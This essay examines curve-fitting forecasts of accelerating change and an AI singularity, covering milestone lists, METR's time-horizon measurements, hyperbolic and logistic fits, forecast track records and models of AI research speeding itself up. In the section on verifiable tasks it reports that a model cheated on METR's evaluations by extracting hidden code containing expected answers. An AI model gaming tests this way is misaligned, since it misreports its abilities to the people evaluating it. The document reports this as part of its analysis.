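The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of species in Kurzweil's chart, which counts mammals, primates and humans as advances even though the ancestry of cows has similar divisions. By that measure, the ancestors of cows advanced as fast as ours for the first few billion years. Modis's list has the same bias. All seven of its milestones between 30 million and 200,000 years ago concern apes and humans, including the first orangutans and the split from chimpanzees. Biologists divide recent human ancestry especially finely because it is our own, which makes evolution appear to speed up as it gets closer to humans.

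Korotayev himself had "lots of complaints" about the selection and dating of milestones in both lists, and began to take the lists seriously only after fitting curves to them. His main defence is that Modis and Panov worked independently. They shared no sources, and they give the same name and the same date to only one milestone, the origin of life. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov seven, with little agreement between them. Korotayev thought that two such different lists were unlikely to yield nearly the same curve by accident.

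The lists came from separate sources, so neither was copied from the other, but the two men may still have shared habits in choosing events. Both made their lists within a few years of 2000, followed the line that leads to modern humans and ended with an event from the 1990s. The differences between the lists also weaken the argument. If many different events give the same curve, the curve can't depend much on which events one picks. That could be because a general law governs all of them, as Korotayev believes, or because people who make such lists tend to space the events in the same way. One would expect a good fit in either case.

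Modis had himself considered the effect of memory in a 2012 book chapter, where he wondered whether there had been any acceleration at all. He recalled a woman who told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. In 2025 he answered his own objection, arguing that people will not forget the most important events and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting.

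Memory can affect how finely people divide the recent past. Modis's new list has three milestones since 1950 but none between about 1769 and 1896, a period that included railways, the telegraph and the germ theory of disease. A Victorian compiling such a list would probably have chosen different milestones.

### Possible causes of a real acceleration

Bellina and colleagues suggest that the acceleration, if it is real, happens because new things come from combining existing ones. In their model, every milestone makes further combinations possible and multiplies the rate of new milestones by a constant, about 1.7 for Modis's list and 1.8 for Panov's. The rate then follows a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, as in Korotayev's fits. They chose this model because they knew of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, so it shows only that combination could produce such a curve.

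They also criticize earlier authors for equating the milestones with world population. The number of people followed a hyperbola, but the total number of milestones grows only logarithmically, because the hyperbola describes the rate at which they occur.

Korotayev had acknowledged this difference but still thought the two were connected, through the feedback between population and invention that Kremer described. He cites Fomin's finding that population multiplied by about 2.5 to 2.8 from each of Panov's revolutions to the next, roughly the factor by which the gaps shrank. This adds less support than it seems to, because a population on a hyperbola doubles whenever the time left halves, so any events evenly spaced on that scale will show the same agreement. The feedback also can't explain the milestones that came before humans, though Korotayev argues that biological evolution followed hyperbolas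 of its own.

### Modis's S-curve

Modis uses the same gaps to argue that change is about to slow. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, then assumes that all 28 are equally important. The complexity each one adds is therefore inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. This is Korotayev's rate multiplied by a constant, so it doesn't independently measure how complex the world has become.

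Modis plotted this complexity against the number of the milestone rather than calendar time, and fitted two curves. One is exponential, and each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before. The other is a logistic curve for total complexity, so the amount each milestone adds rises to a peak and then falls. He then converted the results back into dates.

| Milestone | Exponential | Logistic |
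|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential forecast has an endpoint, although Modis's table stops just short of it. The first gap, from 1995 to 2009, is 14 years, and each later gap is shorter by a factor of 2.1. Adding them all up gives

14 + 6.6 + 3.2 + 1.5 + … ≈ 26.6 years,

so infinitely many milestones should have arrived by about 2022. An exponential in milestone number is thus a hyperbola in calendar time, with the same average spacing that lies behind Korotayev's fit. Kurzweil's exponential growth runs in calendar time and has no such endpoint. The failure of Modis's exponential is therefore weak evidence against Kurzweil's dates, although Modis presents it as evidence against the Singularity.

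In the logistic forecast, the gaps between milestones lengthen in a rough mirror image of how they shortened in the past. After 2033, they grow from 45 years to 68, 124 and 245.

Modis reports that the two curves fit about equally well except at the most recent point. His figures imply that the exponential curve predicted the milestone after 1950 for around 1979, but he dated it to 1995. Most of the evidence for a peak therefore comes from one 45-year gap. Kurzweil's chart counts the personal computer as a separate event, 14 years before the World Wide Web, and that date roughly matches the exponential's prediction.

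Modis also prefers the logistic curve, or S-curve, for a general reason. He argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every real exponential is part of an S-curve. The S-curve falls visibly behind the exponential once growth reaches about 13 percent of its ceiling, so a trend that still looks exponential must be below that level. He also thinks that growth below 10 percent of its ceiling can't have much effect on society. By this argument, any trend that seems about to explode is between those two levels and can grow only another seven to tenfold.

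The 10 percent figure is a rule of thumb, and growth to even a small fraction of a very high ceiling can transform the world. Modis reasonably believes that all growth ends, but that does not show that this growth is ending now. He also acknowledges that a new S-curve may begin after an old one ends, though he expects slow growth in between.

Modis's dates come without descriptions of what will happen. Boyer had offered him two future milestones without dates: people devastate other species and the environment, and then people disappear. Modis observed that these might correspond to 2033 and 2078. On what he called a more positive and realistic note, he proposed a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and biotechnology for 2033, and teleportation or the creation of life for 2078.

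### Whether AI counts as a milestone

Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, compared the forecasts with events. The exponential curve predicted three milestones by then, but he had seen none. By his 2022 paper, five were missing. He wrote that there had been many small advances since the 1990s, but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

He was judging his own forecast, and he had no rule for deciding what was big enough to count. The smartphone, gene editing and the deep-learning systems of the 2010s each had supporters. The count would be more convincing if people who did not know the forecasts had made it.

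A year later, events led Modis to reconsider, and he now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, the transistor and the printing press. For his new analysis, he dropped all events before humans and compiled 128 events from several sources. ChatGPT supplied 25 of them, which he checked and edited. He also asked more than 100 Nobel laureates for suggestions by email, and the paper lists suggestions from two. He grouped the events into 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI.

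Some of the old dates changed a great deal, but the shape of the curve hardly did. The 2002 list put the emergence of *Homo sapiens* 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire 325,000 years ago. The new list reverses their order, with fire 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* about 267,000 years ago.

If AI in 2023 counts as the next milestone, it came 28 years after the Internet. The logistic curve had predicted a gap of 38 years, which was ten years too long, and the exponential had predicted 14, which was fourteen years too short. The logistic did better, especially since the exponential also predicted four more milestones by 2021. But the 28-year gap is much shorter than the previous one of 45 years, so by Modis's own measure complexity was still rising quickly when he had expected it to level off.

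He accommodated this by moving the peak from the Internet, where the earlier fit had put it, to three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI. Kelly complained that the singularity always seems to be just ahead, and Modis's peak has likewise stayed close to the present so far. Modis still concludes that the decline is about to begin, and expects the next two milestones between 2050 and 2052 and between 2085 and 2092.

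It would be hard to leave AI off such a list, given what it can already do in mathematics and programming, but it is unclear how many entries it deserves. Modis combined electricity, radio, cars, aeroplanes and Einstein's physics into one milestone, and a historian in 2100 might combine the Internet and AI. In that case, there would have been no new milestone since the 1990s, and the logistic forecast of 2033 could still prove correct.

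Someone else might divide AI into several milestones. Korotayev's formula for Modis's list, continued from 1995, gives milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. That person could choose the success of neural networks at recognizing images for the first, the first large language models to write fluently or mRNA vaccines for the second, and the latest AI achievements for the others. The same few years can thus support a slowdown or a singularity, depending on how one groups the events.

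From 2029, when the hyperbola reaches infinity, the forecasts will be easier to tell apart. Modis's new curve predicts no event comparable to AI or the Internet before 2050, so a single such event in the 2030s would count against it, provided that he or someone else added it to the list of milestones.

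## Curves fitted to measurements of AI progress

Tests of AI systems avoid one weakness of milestone lists, because researchers set the tasks and the scoring rules before they see the results. The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system can complete with a stated success rate. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the AI takes.

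### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. For most tasks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it takes an average of the times of those who succeeded. In March 2026 METR was using about 230 tasks from about 80 families. Each AI system attempts every task several times and either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, in this case to describe how success falls as tasks get longer:

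p = 1/(1 + (h/H)ᵇ).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person h hours, and b sets how quickly success falls with task length. When h equals H, the chance is one half, so H is the 50 percent time horizon. If H is 2 hours and b is 0.8, a system succeeds on 75 percent of half-hour tasks and 25 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is 21 minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent chance of success at its horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but that chance varied from task to task. It always passed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

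### The horizon in late 2026

In January 2026 METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, and every 130.8 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model's limits.

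On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

An exponential curve gives a date only if a threshold is chosen. Going from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year in mid-2028. At the older rate of one doubling every 196.5 days, it would do so at the end of 2029.

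Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on these dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and rough estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a threshold date by about four months.

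The choice of tasks matters much more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares two estimates of the horizon at 80 percent success. Extrapolating METR's chart using another index of AI ability gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's data on work inside the company give 12 minutes, which is seven doublings shorter, a lag of about two years. Naam also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the lag will grow.

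Part of the difference comes from how easy the work is to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. But a model can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task. In June 2026 METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how one counted its attempts to cheat, which included extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

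### The hyperbola that seemed to fit better

After METR added GPT-5, a post on the forum LessWrong proposed that the horizon was heading for infinity. Its author fitted the curve

H = C/(t* − t)^q,

where a larger q makes the final rise steeper for a given time remaining. An ordinary hyperbola has q = 1.

| q | Blow-up date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |

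The last date is two days after the one in von Foerster's population equation, a coincidence the author noticed. Larger values of q fitted even better, but the author stopped at 3, partly because exponents of this kind are usually small in physics. With q = 1, the squared error was a third of the error for an exponential.

In a reply, the user gjm examined the code and found that it had fitted the two curves differently. The program fitted the hyperbola by minimizing squared errors in the horizons, and the exponential by minimizing squared errors in their logarithms. It then evaluated the exponential fit by its errors in the original units.

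The two methods weight the same proportional error very differently. On a logarithmic scale, predicting two minutes instead of one is as bad as predicting two hours instead of one. In ordinary units, the second squared error is 3,600 times as large. An exponential fitted to logarithms therefore gives as much weight to old models with tiny horizons as to recent ones, and does badly on a score that the recent ones dominate. When gjm fitted the exponential in the same way as the hyperbola, the ranking reversed.

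| Curve | Errors minimized in | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | Original units | 0.209 |
| Exponential, as in the post | Logarithms | 1.292 |
| Exponential, corrected | Original units | 0.107 |

A hyperbola fitted to the logarithms did far worse, with an error of about 6.9. The author accepted the correction and added a notice to the post. METR had also found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola or a straight line.

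The reply did not establish that growth would stay exponential. gjm also tried a double exponential, which looked almost identical over the data but predicted much faster growth, and an S-curve, which predicted much slower growth. The S-curve had a lower error, which was unsurprising because it had more adjustable constants.

The time horizons of later models grew faster than gjm's exponential, which doubles every four and a half months. Extrapolated from GPT-5, the exponential gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of under 6 hours, while a hyperbola with q = 2 gives about 21 hours. METR's estimate is 12 hours, with a confidence interval that includes both figures. By November 2026 the exponential had reached about 24 hours, which is less than a working week. By then all three blow-up dates had passed, and the horizon was still finite.

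The doubling time has nevertheless become shorter. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and the 3.6-month figure is about 110 days. An ordinary hyperbola reaches infinity 135 days after a doubling that takes 135 days, so the doubling time has shortened far too slowly to fit that curve. A single switch from a slower exponential to a faster one could explain much of the shortening.

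Some of the earlier speed-up may also come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and a steadily improving system will appear to speed up in this range. The best models had passed it by 2025, so this cannot explain the latest acceleration. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures equal steps in AI ability, and without one it is unclear what exponential improvement in ability would mean.

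### A horizon of 444 billion minutes

Another LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, predicted a blow-up in a different measure of an AI system's horizon, the task length beyond which people are more reliable than the system. It compares AI systems with the people who attempted METR's tasks, who also failed more often as tasks got longer.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In METR's fits, their logarithm falls along a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. If the line is a − b ln h for the AI and A − B ln h for people, the two cross where

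ln h = (a − A)/(b − B).

The AI does better on short tasks, so a is larger than A. As b falls towards B, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon goes to infinity. This only requires that the AI's success fall off no faster than people's as tasks get longer, which is quite possible and does not mean the AI has unlimited ability.

A hyperbola fitted to this measure reached infinity around mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. But METR's human participants had weak incentives to succeed. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same model's horizon would be 35.9 minutes. The post concluded that METR needed better human data, and found that an exponential still described the ordinary 50 percent horizon better than a hyperbola did.

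### Pedersen's Tuesday in 2034

Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (February 2026) fitted hyperbolas to five series instead of one and predicted the singularity for 18 July 2034, with a countdown to the millisecond. Pedersen called the exercise "unhinged" but described the method carefully.

He used the curve

y = k/(t* − t) + c,

with separate constants k and c for each series. If t* is far enough away, a short stretch of this hyperbola is practically a straight line. For data that lie along a line, the fit therefore keeps improving as t* moves later, and the computer returns whatever date marks the end of its search. To avoid this, Pedersen accepted a date only if the fit was best there and got worse on both sides.

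| Series | Result |
|---|---|
| Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | Straight line |
| Text processed per dollar, on a logarithmic scale | Straight line |
| Time between major AI releases, inverted | Straight line |
| AI papers on "emergent" behaviour in the past 12 months | Hyperbola |
| Share of code written by GitHub's Copilot | Only two data points |

Only the count of papers had a blow-up date. Removing that series moved the forecast to the edge of the search range, while removing any other left the forecast unchanged. Soon after publication, a reader found that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

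He concluded that machines were improving steadily while people were "freaking out" ever faster. In his view, 2034 was when society would lose its ability to make coherent decisions about AI. He thought the disruption had already begun, with companies cutting jobs because of what AI might do and governments writing laws too slowly to keep up.

The paper count does not measure such effects directly. It also rises when there are more researchers or when a word becomes fashionable. The other series do not show that machines improve at a constant rate either. Pedersen fitted the logarithm of text processed per dollar, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth.

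MMLU scores could not have grown to infinity, whatever happened to AI, because they cannot exceed 100 percent. A hyperbola that is at 50 percent 20 years before its endpoint reaches 100 percent 10 years before it and 200 percent five years before it. Real scores have to level off as they approach the maximum, even if the systems taking the test continue to improve quickly. The odds of a correct answer have no upper limit, rising from 9 to 1 at 90 percent to 99 to 1 at 99 percent, but on a test with a limited number of questions they soon depend on a handful of mistakes.

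### A forecast of a slowdown after 2024

Counts of papers have also supported the opposite forecast. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) argued that AI develops in waves, each following a logistic curve. Their main data were the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They fitted

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)),

where each wave i adds aᵢ systems in total, is fastest at its midpoint mᵢ and lasts longer if wᵢ is larger.

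| Wave | Midpoint | Systems added in total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

On this curve, the number of notable systems roughly doubles between 2023 and 2040, but the third wave levels off between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts a fourth. A logistic curve fitted to AI papers from 2008 to 2023 also had its midpoint in late 2024. Jin and colleagues concluded that the Singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

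The three-wave curve had an R² of 0.9996, against 0.945 for an exponential. A log-periodic power law, related to the formula with ever shorter swings that Johansen and Sornette fitted to world population, has a singularity at a finite date and fitted almost as well as the three-wave curve, with an R² of 0.9995. A measure that penalizes extra constants also put the two curves almost level. The three-wave curve had a clear advantage only in average percentage error, 3 percent against 15, which gives the small numbers of the early decades as much weight as the recent ones. The data are therefore much stronger evidence against a simple exponential than against a singularity.

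The estimate of the slowdown is also fragile because the data end before the third wave's midpoint, and a wave's ceiling is hard to estimate from such early data. When Jin and colleagues fitted systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between them separately, the latest waves had midpoints in about 2018, 2023 and 2022 respectively, all earlier than the midpoint for the total.

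Progress in AI capabilities did not peak in 2024. Time horizons have since doubled faster, and Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress in other fields may not have sped up as much, because answers in these two are easy to check automatically, which makes it easier to train AI on them.

These results are evidence against using the number of systems as a guide to their ability, but they do not refute the forecast for the number itself. The fitted rate is only about 8 percent below its peak at the end of 2026, a drop that ordinary year-to-year variation could hide, but it should be about a third below by 2030. Even then, someone could defend the forecast by calling the models trained since 2024 to reason at length a fourth wave, because Jin and colleagues did not define what would count as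 a breakthrough.

### Knowing that a curve must bend

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) accepts that no exponential can continue forever, but objects to inferring from this that a particular trend is about to flatten. He gives examples of forecasters who predicted flattening too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Solar forecasters repeatedly predicted that new installations would plateau, but installations kept growing. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and forecast a slowdown, but the next model released was far above their curve.

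He argues that the best way to predict a bend is to understand what drives the trend. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can estimate when an epidemic will slow. For AI, people can estimate how many data centres companies will build, but nobody knows how long researchers will keep finding better training methods.

For a trend one doesn't understand at all, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that it will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime, the chance that a trend of age T lasts at least another s years is

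T/(T + s).

Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least seven more years is 7/14, or one half, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent.

These odds depend on the start date chosen for the trend. The faster growth in time horizons began in about 2024, and the rule gives a two-year-old trend an even chance of ending within another two years. The rule doesn't specify whether the relevant trend is the growth of AI in general or its recent pace, and a forecaster who can answer that already understands something about the cause. Alexander's main point still holds. Anyone who expects AI to level off before some particular ability needs a reason for placing the limit there, beyond the general fact that growth ends.

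### How recent forecasts have scored

Forecasters who expected AI progress to slow down or keep its older pace have done badly since early 2025. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

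| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

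The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd also reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

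Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure between it and the older one. The choice matters even over 18 months, in which a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about sixfold and one that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold. Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026, when she forecast a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of more than 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

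*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, by contrast predicted faster progress than occurred. It described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 percent and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. He and most others were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

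The record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a return to the pace of 2019–2024, but it gives much less support to a date such as 2045. Over 18 months, an exponential, a hyperbola and a logistic curve can all pass through nearly the same points, so forecasters can be right about the next model while using a curve that fails later. The correct forecasts also amount to fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because the same improvements in training raised scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks.

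Small errors in the growth rate also compound. Between late 2026 and 2045, a quantity that doubles every four months grows more than ten million times as much as one that doubles every seven. Growth at either rate would have to continue despite limits on money, chips and electricity that can't be detected from 18 months of data.

Von Foerster's equation passed a test ten times as long, with population still ahead of its prediction after fifteen years, but it later failed.

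## Models in which AI research speeds itself up

Population stopped following von Foerster's curve because families began to have fewer children, and no fit to the old figures could have shown when that would happen. Some researchers therefore model a cause of growth instead of fitting a curve. They assume that AI systems do research that improves AI systems, the feedback loop I. J. Good described in 1965, and write an equation for it. They then estimate the strength of the feedback from data and work out what kind of growth follows. It may be hyperbolic, exponential or slower than exponential, and only hyperbolic growth has a blow-up date.

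In a simple model by Kendiukhov, AI ability doubles every 18 months while people design the AI. Once the AI matches its engineers, it takes over their work, and its growth rate then rises in proportion to its ability. An AI that starts at a hundredth of human ability catches up after about ten years, and its ability becomes infinite 2.2 years later. Kendiukhov meant these numbers only as an illustration. The ten years depend on the level chosen for human ability, while the 2.2 years come from the feedback between ability and growth.

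### The research equation

Most recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power it needs to reach a given performance, and let E be the amount of research effort. Then

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software quality:

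growth rate = c × E^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve twice as fast, and if λ is smaller, the doubling has less effect because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the quality of the software halves the growth rate that the same effort sustains.

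As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it and that the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same machines run twice as many artificial researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = C × A^(1+λ−β),

with C = ck^λ. The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, in other words if

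r = λ/β

is greater than 1. In that case A becomes infinite on a finite date. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the feedback fades. The loop resembles Kremer's for population, with software in place of births and an allowance for ideas that get harder to find.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put numbers into this equation. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. Better software alone currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, so the doublings would take 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, and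 so on. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

### A blow-up after 16.7 months

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated when the same equation reaches infinity. If g is the growth rate at the start, the time to blow-up is

1/((λ − β) × g).

A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to g = 0.154 per month, which puts the blow-up at 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months. This is slightly earlier than the 17 months in which Chan and colleagues expect a tenfold speed-up, because they held the pace constant within each doubling. In the smooth equation, growth accelerates during the first doubling, so it takes 3.9 months instead of 4.5. Setting the first doubling to 4.5 months moves the blow-up to 19 months.

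Li and colleagues say that such numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts. Chan and colleagues likewise treat infinite progress as a sign that the equation no longer applies, and note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. The 16.7 months also can't yet be converted to a calendar date, because they begin when AI takes over all the research and the equation doesn't specify when that happens.

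### How well anyone knows r

The values of λ and β are averages of estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They measured effort by counting the papers published in each field. They had only an average rate of improvement for software quality, and assumed it had been constant. The central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent range for language models was 1.1 to 3.2, but the ranges for the other two fields extended below 1, and the widest went from 0.4 to 2.7.

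Counting papers misses ideas that come from other areas of research. Language models, for instance, rely on residual connections, which link the layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew very fast in the same years, so the estimates may credit researchers with progress that came from larger machines, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low.

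Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure of research inputs, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing since late 2022. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. On a logarithmic scale, they estimated that software quality grew by 1.1 a year, staff by 0.85 and computing by 1.3. If computing counts for two-thirds of research inputs, those inputs grew by about 1.15 a year. This gives an r of 0.96, just below the threshold rather than above it.

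The estimated λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones assumed that λ could not exceed 1. If effort and software both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, r, so lowering both in proportion leaves r unchanged. But the blow-up date depends on the difference between λ and β, as the table shows for a starting doubling time of 4.5 months.

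| λ | β | r | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 1.01 | 1.9 | 7 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 16.7 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months |
| 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 65 months |

So even an exact value of r would settle whether this equation blows up, but not when.

### When ideas arrive at random

Li and colleagues also modelled progress as separate ideas that arrive at random, instead of smooth growth. Each idea improves the software by the same percentage, and better software shortens the expected wait for the next idea. The model then gives a probability distribution for the blow-up date, and the width of that distribution depends on how much each idea improves the software. The results below again use λ − β = 0.39 and a comparable starting pace.

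| Improvement from each idea | Average time to blow-up | 90 percent range | Chance of blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | Almost zero |
| 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7 percent |
| Twofold | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14 percent |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20 percent |

Long and short waits average out when progress consists of many small ideas, but a single slow discovery can delay everything when progress depends on a few large ones. Nobody has measured the typical size of an idea, so the width of the distribution is uncertain. Randomness does not change the threshold for a blow-up, which in this model is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise.

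As the date approaches, the uncertainty about it shrinks in calendar time but not in proportion to the time left. With ideas that double software quality, the 90 percent range for the remaining time always runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. The range is 9.7 to 31.9 months when a doubling takes 4.5 months, and 2.1 to 7.1 months when it takes one month. A government that needs a year to prepare and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing in time would have to start while doublings still took at least 5.6 months. In the example, doublings take less time than that from the start.

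These ranges assume that r is known. To account for uncertainty in r, Li and colleagues chose a distribution that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's ranges, 0.73 to 2.09. It gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to blow-up is 17.3 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The average is infinite because the time to blow-up grows without limit as r gets closer to 1.

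In the model, an observer who allows a 5 percent chance of error either way needs 130 ideas to tell acceleration from steady growth if each idea brings a 1 percent improvement. Those ideas take about 6.6 months to arrive, which leaves about ten months before the blow-up. If each idea doubles software quality, the observer needs only nine, but they take more than 17 months to arrive, which leaves less than two. These estimates are optimistic because the imaginary observer sees every idea and knows the original pace. Real observers see research papers and new models, often long after the ideas behind them.

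### The time it takes to go round the loop

The research equation sets no minimum time for any step of research, so it gives absurd results when the workforce grows suddenly. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers on its existing computers, give or take a factor of ten. Adding them to a staff of 2,000 would multiply the number of researchers by 10,000. With λ = 1.40, progress would speed up about 400,000-fold, and software would double in efficiency every 30 seconds. Ho and Whitfill object that experiments take time to run and that some discoveries have to come before others. They also point out that economists developed the equation for economies whose research inputs grew by a few percent a year.

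Li and colleagues examined what happens if new software joins the research effort only after a fixed delay, D. During any period of length D, the artificial researchers at work are all versions that existed when the period began. Their number is finite, so they can make only finite progress in that time. Only finitely many such periods pass before any given date, so A never becomes infinite, whatever the value of r.

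Growth can still be very fast. With r = 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that has gone through 100 doublings would go through another 100 in the next 6.4 months and 200 more in the 6.4 months after that. The proof requires all the feedback to pass through the delay, so it doesn't cover a system that can also improve itself instantly.

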